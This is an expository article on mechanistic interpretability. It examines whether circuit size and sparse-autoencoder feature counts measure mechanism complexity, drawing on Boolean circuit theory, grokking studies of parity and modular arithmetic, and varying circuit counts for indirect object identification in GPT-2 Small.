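# Circuit size and active feature counts as measures of how complex a learned mechanism is

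## What is counted, and why a measure of complexity is wanted

Circuit size and active feature counts describe how much of a neural network takes part in producing a behavior. Circuit size is the number of parts, or of connections between parts, that still reproduce the behavior when a researcher disables the rest. An active feature count is the number of entries from a learned dictionary needed to describe the network's internal state at one moment. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by the computations inside it. Either number might seem to measure complexity, with a smaller count meaning a simpler behavior.

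A measure of complexity could help developers predict how a network will behave in new situations. Training never fully determines what a network learns, because many different goals fit the same training data. Suppose a developer trains a robot to fetch a ball, and the ball is the only red object in the training rooms. "Fetch the ball" and "fetch the red thing" then earn the same reward, but they lead to different behavior in a room with a red cup and a blue ball. If training favors simple solutions, the robot has more probably learned whichever goal is simpler, so a developer who could measure simplicity could predict which object the robot will fetch in that room.

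A goal's complexity depends on how much machinery it takes inside this particular network, given what is already there. Its English wording doesn't measure this, because the network does not store its goal as an English phrase. If the robot has a detector for red and nothing that responds to round shapes, the color goal may need only a few extra connections. The premise about training therefore has no clear meaning until someone can say which of two goals is simpler inside the network. Interpretability researchers already count parts, so their counts are an obvious candidate for the measure.

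In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities in it, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank the same explanations differently. Circuit size and active feature counts are entity counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn in a footnote that it is not always clear what makes one entity, and that an intricate entity adds no more to the count than a trivial one. They also describe a case in which two groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and arrived at contradictory mechanisms, though both had looked valid. A count of parts measures an explanation, so it is informative about the network only if the explanation is right.

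### From a network to a graph

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. In a transformer, the dominant architecture, every layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block of neurons, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, which later layers take as input. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can separate them and study which later parts each one affects. The researcher can then draw the network as a graph, with a node for every contributor and an edge wherever one feeds another.

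A circuit is a subgraph of that graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular behavior, as defined in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A component is any unit that a researcher counts, whether an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature, or an edge between two of these. The choice of units is called the decomposition, and the network does not determine it. One study may treat a whole head as a single node, while another splits the head into its internal parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a longer sentence can produce a larger circuit from the same neurons.

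Neurons have a drawback as units, which is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding better ones. It takes the activations h at one place in the model, a list of d numbers. An encoder turns h into a longer list z, often several times as long, in which nearly all entries are zero. Each entry of z has its own fixed direction among the activations. A decoder multiplies every direction by its coefficient in z and adds up the results, which gives a copy ĥ of the original. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

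‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the copying error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

The set of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry in it is a feature. A feature is active when its coefficient is not zero. L0 is the number of active features, which papers usually average over tokens. Raising λ lowers L0 but makes the copy less accurate. In the top-k variant, the researcher sets the maximum number of active features, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range. An L0 of 32 may therefore be the researcher's setting rather than a property of the model. The error in the copy, h − ĥ, is one form of the residual, which is the part of the model's activity or behavior that the chosen components leave unexplained.

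A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. Its features therefore describe a computation rather than a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and every later one. Researchers use these features to draw attribution graphs, which show the features active on a single prompt and how they influence each other and the output.

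### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Researchers find out which components a behavior depends on by ablating some of them and measuring what changes. Ablating a component means replacing its activity with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input. Arora and colleagues apply this method to subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should continue with "are", not "is". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" measures how strongly the model favors the correct verb.

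To search for a circuit, Arora and colleagues estimate how much each component influences the logit difference, keep the k components with the highest estimates, replace the activity of every other component with its average over a dataset, and run the model again. Repeating this for many values of k gives a curve of performance against size. A published circuit size is usually the value of k on such a curve at which somebody judged the performance good enough.

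The standard measure of performance is faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the score, averaged over the dataset; M is the full model; C is the circuit running with everything else ablated; and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the score measures how strongly the model favors the right verb, and that it averages 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, and 3.7 for a circuit of 100 neurons. Then faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80 percent of the behavior. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores avoids crediting the circuit with the preference that remains when every component is ablated.

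This ratio is only loosely a "share", because it can exceed 1. Some components push toward the wrong verb, and ablating them can leave a circuit that scores higher than the whole model. If the 100 neurons scored 5.3 in the example, their faithfulness would be 1.2. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that are ambiguous until their later words arrive, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in the larger Gemma-2-2b. It is hard to know what the size of either circuit would measure, because at 0.07 the listed components mostly fail to reproduce the behavior, and at 3.48 the list presumably omits components that suppress it.

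Researchers also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The same formula then gives what Arora and colleagues call completeness, which should be near 0. If the model still scored the right verb 1.5 higher than the wrong one without the circuit's 100 neurons, completeness would be (1.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.25. This would suggest that other components can do part of the same work and that the circuit is too small.

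All of these figures depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks the procedure into six choices: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer branches; what value to substitute; which token positions to change; whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one; and whether to operate on the circuit or on everything outside it. The published methods it compares all differ from one another in at least one of these choices. Reporting only that "the circuit has 100 nodes" therefore leaves out most of what someone would need to repeat the count.

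### Gates

Theorists of computation faced a similar difficulty decades ago and addressed it by counting the gates in circuits. A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. A Boolean circuit computes such a function with gates, each of which applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT to input bits or to the results of earlier gates. The complexity of the function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. That number depends on which gates are allowed.

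Wegener (1987), in *The Complexity of Boolean Functions*, proves that the choice of gate set changes circuit size by at most a constant factor, provided both sets are finite and complete. A set of gates is complete if circuits made from it can compute every Boolean function. Given two such sets, A and B, each B gate can therefore be replaced by a circuit of A gates. If c is the size of the largest of these replacements, when each is made as small as possible, then replacing every gate in a function's smallest B circuit gives an A circuit for the same function with at most c times as many gates. The factor c depends only on the two gate sets, so it is the same however many inputs the function has.

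The parity of n bits, for example, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, and a chain of n − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of n. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because the output depends on all n bits and each gate combines only two signals into one. Without XOR gates, x XOR y can be computed with four gates as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), so 4(n − 1) gates are enough for n bits. Wegener gives this as the exact minimum, crediting a 1973 result by Red'kin.

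| Gates allowed | Smallest circuit for the parity of n bits | For n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All two-input gates, including XOR | n − 1 | 7 |
| AND, OR and NOT, with NOT gates free of charge | 3(n − 1) | 21 |
| AND, OR and NOT | 4(n − 1) | 28 |
| AND and NOT only | 7(n − 1) | 49 |

The four sizes here are for the same function and differ by fixed factors. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, show that every smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for parity is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each of which computes the XOR of two bits or its negation. This is true whether or not NOT gates count toward the size, so that choice changes the total but not the arrangement of blocks.

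The theorem does not, however, guarantee that two particular functions keep the same ranking when the set of gates changes, which limits its use for comparing goals. With AND, OR and NOT gates, the parity of two bits takes four gates and their OR takes one. With XOR and AND gates, which also form a complete set if the constant 1 is available, parity takes one gate and OR takes three, as (x XOR y) XOR (x AND y). The ranking is reversed, though the theorem still holds. Wegener deals with this by comparing whole sequences of functions as n grows. A function that needs n² gates then counts as harder than one that needs 11n, even though it needs fewer gates for every n below 11. But "fetch the ball" and "fetch the red thing" are two particular functions with no n to increase, so this method can't determine which is simpler.

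Minimum sizes are also hard to establish. Carmosino and colleagues list six kinds of function for which theorists have proved lower limits on circuit size, and parity is the only one whose exact minimum was known. For a circuit taken from a neural network, there is usually no proven lower limit, so when a search finds that 200 neurons are enough, 150 might be enough too.

### Programs

The other classical notion of complexity is based on the length of a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string that repeats "ab" sixteen times has a short program, "print ab 16 times". A random string of the same length generally has no program shorter than one that contains the string itself.

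Program length depends on the programming language, and here too a theorem limits the damage. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for language 2, written in language 1. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in language 2 turns it into a program in language 1. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

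This guarantee limits the change to an added constant, whereas the one for gates limits it to a constant factor, and neither ensures that two objects of similar complexity keep their order. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, changing the language hardly matters for strings with complexities in the millions of bits, but it can reverse the order of two strings whose complexities differ by 500 bits. No program can compute K(s) for every string, so in practice one compresses the string as well as possible, which gives an upper bound.

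### Why neither guarantee covers a learned dictionary

Both proofs require a set of basic operations that is fixed before the function or string is chosen. The factor c for gates is the largest number of gates needed to build any one gate in a finite list. The constant c for programs is the length of an interpreter written without knowledge of the string. An SAE dictionary meets neither condition, because its entries are learned from the network under study and the researcher can make it as large as computing power allows.

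A dictionary could have one entry that is active exactly when the subject of the sentence is plural, and whose direction raises the logit of "are". The circuit for agreement on plural subjects would then have a single node. A much harder behavior would also have a single node if it were given its own entry, so the counts don't show which behavior is more complex. One could try to translate back by replacing each entry with the neurons it summarizes, but the size of that replacement is the complexity we were trying to measure. The factor c has no upper limit, because there is no limit to the possible entries. In terms of programs, the dictionary is the interpreter, and a count of active features leaves out its complexity. Counting bits instead of parts tries to include it.

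Two papers on SAEs describe the extreme case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have no interesting structure, because it stores a separate entry for every point. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers a dictionary with one row for each activation in the dataset. L0 is then 1, the lowest possible value, but the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the text.

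Turán and Vatan (1997), in *On the Computation of Boolean Functions by Analog Circuits of Bounded Fan-In*, study circuits whose gates work with real numbers instead of bits, and note that complexity then depends heavily on the choice of gates. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that with ordinary gates, almost every function of n bits needs a circuit whose size grows roughly as 2ⁿ/n. With certain real-valued gates, every such function needs only a number of gates proportional to n, because the function's entire table of answers can be stored in the digits of one number and extracted by the gates. The complexity is then in that number, which a gate count does not measure. Neural networks also compute with real-valued units, though with limited precision.

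In practice, nobody trains such dictionaries. A real SAE has a finite width, and its features must help reconstruct activations across a large body of text, which leaves little room for an entry devoted to one behavior. These constraints probably keep most published counts well away from the absurd extreme, but we can't infer from them how far away, and they provide no substitute for c. Training also doesn't settle on one dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

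Counting neurons avoids part of the problem, since a trained model has a fixed, finite set of them. But training shapes those neurons too, so they are not a consistent unit across models. A wider network may use one neuron for something that a narrower network does with several.

### Three tests for a count

A count can still be useful without a theorem to justify it, as long as it works well in practice. We can check this case by case.

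To test how much a count depends on the decomposition, we can count the same behavior in the same model again, at the same faithfulness, using neurons instead of learned features or a dictionary of a different size. Exact agreement is too much to expect, since the gate count for parity on eight bits goes from 7 to 28 when the type of gate changes. But it is reasonable to expect two behaviors to rank in the same order, or the ratio between their counts to stay roughly the same.

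A measure of complexity should account for the residual, the part of the behavior that the circuit doesn't explain. A circuit of 50 features at a faithfulness of 0.6 can't be called simpler than one of 80 features at 0.9, because the missing part could be anything. There can also be unexplained computation inside the circuit. When Arora and colleagues evaluate SAE circuits, they follow a common practice and include the SAE's error term as a node if its estimated influence is high enough. That node adds one to the count, however much unexplained computation it contains.

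Using a count to predict goals requires comparing it between models. The robot that learned to fetch balls and the robot that learned to fetch red things are two networks, each with its own neurons and, if someone trains an SAE on it, its own dictionary. Their counts are comparable only if they use the same kind of unit, the same ablation and the same level of faithfulness, and if there is some reason to think that one unit in the first network does about as much computation as one unit in the second.

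## Small networks whose task is fully known: parity and modular addition

Counting a mechanism's parts is most likely to work as a measure of complexity in a small network that learns a mathematical function, because researchers know exactly what the network should compute and can sometimes work out a very small circuit for it on paper. Many of these networks also go through a transition called grokking. They first get every training example right but do badly on new ones, as if they had memorized the answers. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rises abruptly to nearly 100 percent. A measure of complexity should at least distinguish the mechanism before this transition from the one after it.

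### Effective sparsity in a parity network

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on a version of parity in which each input is a string of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from 1,000 examples which three matter. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Training penalizes large weights, a common practice called weight decay.

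To count the neurons that matter, Merrill and colleagues rank them by the size of their incoming weights and remove them one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. The number of neurons in it is the network's effective sparsity, so a lower number means a sparser network. The full network's predictions don't have to be correct, so the count also works before the network has learned to generalize.

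Effective sparsity falls by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new examples jumps. In five training runs, the active subnetwork ended up with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons out of 1,000. The weights of these neurons begin to grow rapidly just before the transition, while those of the other neurons slowly decay. The count therefore passes the basic test of clearly separating the two mechanisms.

It does worse as a measure of how complex parity itself is. Merrill and colleagues describe three ways to compute the parity of three numbers with such a network. The standard one has eight neurons, one for each combination of values, and a modified version needs six. The smallest has four and works from the sum X of the three numbers:

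output = 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

For X = 3, 1, −1 and −3, this gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, which are the correct products. The constant 1 counts as a neuron because the output layer has no constant of its own. None of the five runs found this solution. Three had a count of 6 and two had a count of 8, although the function needs at most 4, so small differences in the count reflect which solution a run happened to find.

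The method would also miss a smaller circuit inside the trained network if that circuit left out one of the top-ranked neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, and removing neurons in a fixed order tests at most 1,000 of them. Effective sparsity is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

### Frequencies, neurons or weights

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The sum of a and b modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so counting past 112 starts again at 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the possible pairs and worked out how it computes the sums of the other pairs. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about their numerical order.

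The algorithm turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, which places a on a circle. It does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

Finally, each possible answer c receives the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

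A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues adds the scores from five key frequencies. Removing any one of these from its output makes its error much worse, while removing everything except the five reduces the error by 70 percent.

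So researchers understand this mechanism about as well as any in a trained network, and they can still count it in several ways:

| Unit | Count in the same network |
|---|---|
| Key frequencies | 5 |
| Directions in the MLP's activity that determine the output (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) | 10 |
| Neurons with more than 85 percent of their variation explained by one frequency | 433 of 512 |
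| Weights in the whole network, calculated from its dimensions | about 227,000 |

Someone who knows the algorithm would probably count its frequencies and get 5. Counting neurons, as for the parity network, gives 433, because each frequency is spread over many neurons, with 44 for frequency 14 alone.

The number of frequencies also varies between networks that do the same task. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points, they found three or four key frequencies. Across other amounts of data, network depths, moduli and training methods, the number ranged from two to nine. But the two frequencies account for only 64 percent of the variation in that network's logits and the nine for 71 percent, compared with 95 percent for the five in the main network. It is hard to call the two-frequency network simpler when 36 percent of the variation in its logits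 is unexplained.

Using few neurons can conflict with using few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero. None of those networks grokked. The researchers suspect that the penalty pushes a network to use few neurons, which prevents it from learning an algorithm that spreads a few frequencies over many neurons.

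Architecture has a larger effect. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn every available frequency, which is 56 when the modulus is 113. With a second hidden layer or a trained embedding, the number drops to roughly the logarithm of the modulus. They also prove a theorem that explains why so few are enough. For a modulus of 113, it implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 0.4 below the right answer, which scores 4.

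McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, including some that earlier researchers had thought worked differently. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* similarly concludes that the networks converge to the same algorithmic and geometric solution. These findings suggest that interpretability researchers can carry explanations over from one network to another. But if a network with 5 frequencies and one with 56 run the same algorithm, the number of frequencies doesn't measure the algorithm's complexity.

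### Multiplication in two bases

Modular multiplication seemed much more complex than modular addition. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies about equally, while those trained on addition use only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network on multiplication modulo 113 and traced the difference to the order in which one lists the numbers.

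Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. Multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents, so listing the numbers by exponent turns the multiplication table into the table for addition modulo 112. Nguyen analyzed the same trained weights with the numbers in both orders. In the usual order, no frequency stood out and none of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency. In the order of exponents, there were 4 key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency. Nguyen concludes that the earlier reading had mistaken a poor choice of basis for algorithmic complexity.

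Another reason to prefer the count of 4 is that multiplication and addition must be equally complex for the network, even though people find multiplication harder. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols with no built-in order, and renaming the symbols turns multiplication of the nonzero numbers into addition modulo 112. The two tasks are therefore equivalent for a randomly initialized network. The counts of 4 for multiplication and 3 to 5 for addition are consistent with equal complexity, but the dense spectrum is not.

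Nguyen could find the right order because mathematicians already understand modular multiplication. Most language model behaviors have no comparable theory, so a large count could mean either that the mechanism is complex or that the researcher chose the wrong units.

### Parameter norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, account for grokking without counting parts. They use "circuit" loosely, for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. Their measure is efficiency, meaning how large the logits are for a given parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training minimizes

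prediction error + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by making its logits larger, and so more confident. Larger logits need larger weights, which raise the second term. Training therefore strengthens whichever mechanism gives the most logit for its norm and weakens the others.

A memorizing mechanism needs extra norm for every example it stores, while a generalizing one already handles new examples. Memorizing should be more efficient with little data, and generalizing should be more efficient beyond some critical amount. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data to make them generalize. For logits of a given size, the norm grew with the amount of data in the memorizing networks but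 not in the generalizing ones.

The theory also led them to predict an effect they call ungrokking. They took a network that had already generalized and continued training it on a small subset of the data. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the remaining examples fell from 100 percent to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because α affects both mechanisms equally.

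Counting parts might have suggested the same crossover, since storing more examples presumably takes more parts as well as a larger norm. Norm and part count also agree in the parity network, where weight decay leaves only a few active neurons. But they can disagree. Suppose four neurons carry the same signal and the output needs eight times that signal. One weight of 8 would produce it with a squared norm of 64, while four weights of 2 would produce it with a squared norm of only 16, so the solution with more parts has the lower norm.

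The norm can also stay the same while the count changes. If we replace a ReLU neuron with two copies and divide all their incoming and outgoing weights by √2, each copy contributes half of the original output, and the sum of the squared weights is unchanged. The count has doubled, but weight decay favors neither version.

Modular addition is a less artificial case. McCracken and colleagues cite a proof that, in idealized one-layer networks of a given norm, using every frequency gives the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers. They note that a network can also solve the task with a single frequency, but with a poor margin. The simplest solution by number of frequencies therefore does poorly on margin for a given norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

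To predict goals by arguing that training favors the simpler of two, we need a measure of simplicity that training responds to. Weight decay acts on norm, so a count of parts helps with the prediction only to the extent that it tracks norm. Norm alone is probably not enough either. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen networks grok without weight decay, and that norm is only one of several constraints on what a network learns. Another candidate is the local learning coefficient, which roughly describes how freely the weights can change without increasing the error.

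### Many circuits for one behavior

So far we have assumed that a network has one circuit for its task and that the difficulty lies in choosing units. Even with the units fixed, there can be many circuits. Consider a network that computes XOR, the parity of two bits x and y, with four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − y), h₄ = ReLU(y − x)

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

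The network's answer is 1 if its output is above 0.25. The first two neurons alone give the right answer for all four inputs, by adding the bits and correcting for the case where both are 1. The last two alone also do so, by detecting whether either bit exceeds the other. These mechanisms are different and share no neurons, but they are the same size. Six sets of neurons compute XOR: the two pairs, three of the four triples, and the full set.

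In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a given behavior. One strategy they consider is to find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then work out what it computes. They show that this does not guarantee a unique explanation, because several circuits in one network can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

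*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (ICLR 2026) examines when such alternatives arise in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, including an L1 penalty, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

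One possible reason is that a simple task leaves more of the network unused, so there are more ways to draw a circuit. The result makes it harder to use circuits to measure simplicity, because the simplest behaviors would have the least definite circuits. It is unclear whether large language models have this problem to the same degree, since they are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks.

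One reason to discount results from such small tasks is that XOR has only four possible inputs. A circuit qualifies by getting those four right, while a behavior with thousands of test cases would rule out many more candidates. Another reason is that some of the alternative circuits may be trivial. In the four-neuron example, four of the six circuits just add neurons to a smaller one. But the other two are pairs of neurons that no further inputs could separate, because XOR has no others.

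"The size of the circuit" is therefore undefined until someone specifies which circuit. Choosing the smallest determines the size but not the mechanism, because the two pairs above tie for smallest and work differently.

The size of the smallest circuit depends on what the circuit is required to do. In the four-neuron network, the smallest circuit that gives the right answers has two neurons, and two different pairs work. If we also require that the rest of the network fail without the circuit, neither pair qualifies, because the other pair still works, and the smallest circuit has three neurons. If the circuit must reproduce the exact output and not just the right answer, it needs all four. The network's width may also affect the size of the smallest circuit. A wider network contains many more small subsets of neurons, so one of them may reproduce the behavior by chance even if the full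 network computes it in another way. Larger networks also have far too many subsets to check, so their smallest circuits are rarely known.

One way to avoid choosing an interpretation is to test whether two networks share one, without describing it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies how to do this. Such a test could show that two networks use the same mechanism, but it would not measure how complex that mechanism is.

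## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small: one behavior, many circuit sizes

Nobody has worked out how a language model ought to complete an English sentence, so there is no known algorithm to check a count against. But researchers can compare separate counts for the same behavior in the same model. Several groups have counted the parts behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The model's weights are the same each time, so any differences between the counts must come from how the researchers posed the task and how they counted.

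### A circuit of 26 heads

In this task, the model predicts the next word of an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads behind this behavior in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average across all prompts.

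A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the model's computation backward from the output and found 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads | 7 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
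| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass on which token came just before, which the induction heads need |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

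To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activity with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next. The circuit alone reached 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

Each of the 26 heads acts at one position in the sentence. The name movers, for example, act at the last word. The circuit therefore contains 18 percent of the model's heads but only 1.1 percent of its head and token position pairs. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left intact. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so a count of 26 omits some computation that the behavior needs.

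Besides the 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler one with 13 heads, which has no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads for detecting repetition. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. They preferred the larger circuit because of a completeness test, in which they ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether their logit differences stayed close. The larger circuit did better when they chose those heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the heads that would produce the largest gap, the larger circuit's gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The count is 13 if the circuit only has to reproduce the model's logit difference, 26 if it also has to pass the easier completeness tests,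 and unknown if it has to pass the hardest one.

### Searching for edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, rewrote the hand-found circuit as a list of edges to compare it with the results of automatic searches. They split each head into its separate inputs, added the MLPs, and, wherever Wang and colleagues had drawn an arrow between two groups of heads, connected every head in the first group to every head in the second. The resulting circuit had 1,041 of the model's roughly 32,900 edges. Much of that count comes from the rule for connecting groups, because nobody had tested each edge separately.

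Their own method, ACDC, is a greedy search that works backward from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces the signal on each edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one with three different names. It then measures the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently.

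The circuit's size depends on the threshold τ, which the researcher chooses, and nothing in the model determines which value is right. At τ = 0.0575, on a coarser graph that doesn't split the heads, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, and the resulting circuit included the negative name movers but also several heads that weren't on that list.

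ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. It runs the model on the normal and corrupted prompts, takes the difference in each edge's signal between the two runs, and multiplies it by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to a small change in that signal. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest estimates. These estimates are accurate only if the effect of a large change is proportional to that of a small one, and they don't account for how edges depend on each other.

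Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn which edges to keep. They give each edge a number z between 0 and 1, called a mask, and replace the signal y on the edge with

z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ

where ỹ is the signal from the corrupted prompt. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, so that the predictions stay close to the full model's while the number of active edges falls to a target. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Because all the masks change together, the method can take account of edges that matter only in combination.

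Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on prompts from 30 sentence templates, limiting every circuit to 3.4 percent of the model's edges. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. For comparison, choosing at random between the two names gives a divergence of about 0.69. They also found that an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2 percent of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit 2.65 times as large, with 3.2 percent.

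The difference is even larger when circuits are compared at a fixed level of faithfulness. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared two methods by taking the smallest circuit they had evaluated from each that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on validation prompts. The Edge Pruning circuit had 256 to 268 edges, depending on the random starting point. The circuit from EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the normal prompt, had 6,498. That is about 24 times as many, for the same model, task, unit and required score. Some of this difference may come from which circuit sizes they tried.

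| Circuit for indirect object identification | Size | What determined the size |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | Completeness tests |
| Found by hand, simpler version, Wang and colleagues | 13 heads | Matching the full model's score |
| The 26 heads rewritten as edges, Conmy and colleagues | 1,041 edges | Rule for connecting groups of heads |
| ACDC, Conmy and colleagues | 9 heads | τ = 0.0575 |
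| ACDC, Conmy and colleagues | 443 edges | τ = 0.00398 |
| ACDC, Zhang and colleagues | 402 edges | τ = 0.003 |
| EAP-IG, Zhang and colleagues | 6,498 edges | Faithfulness of at least 0.85 |
| Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues | 256–268 edges | Faithfulness of at least 0.85 |

Even the threshold τ isn't directly comparable across studies. A lower τ should keep more edges, but Zhang and colleagues got 402 edges at 0.003, fewer than the 443 that Conmy and colleagues got at 0.00398. The two groups used different code and prompts.

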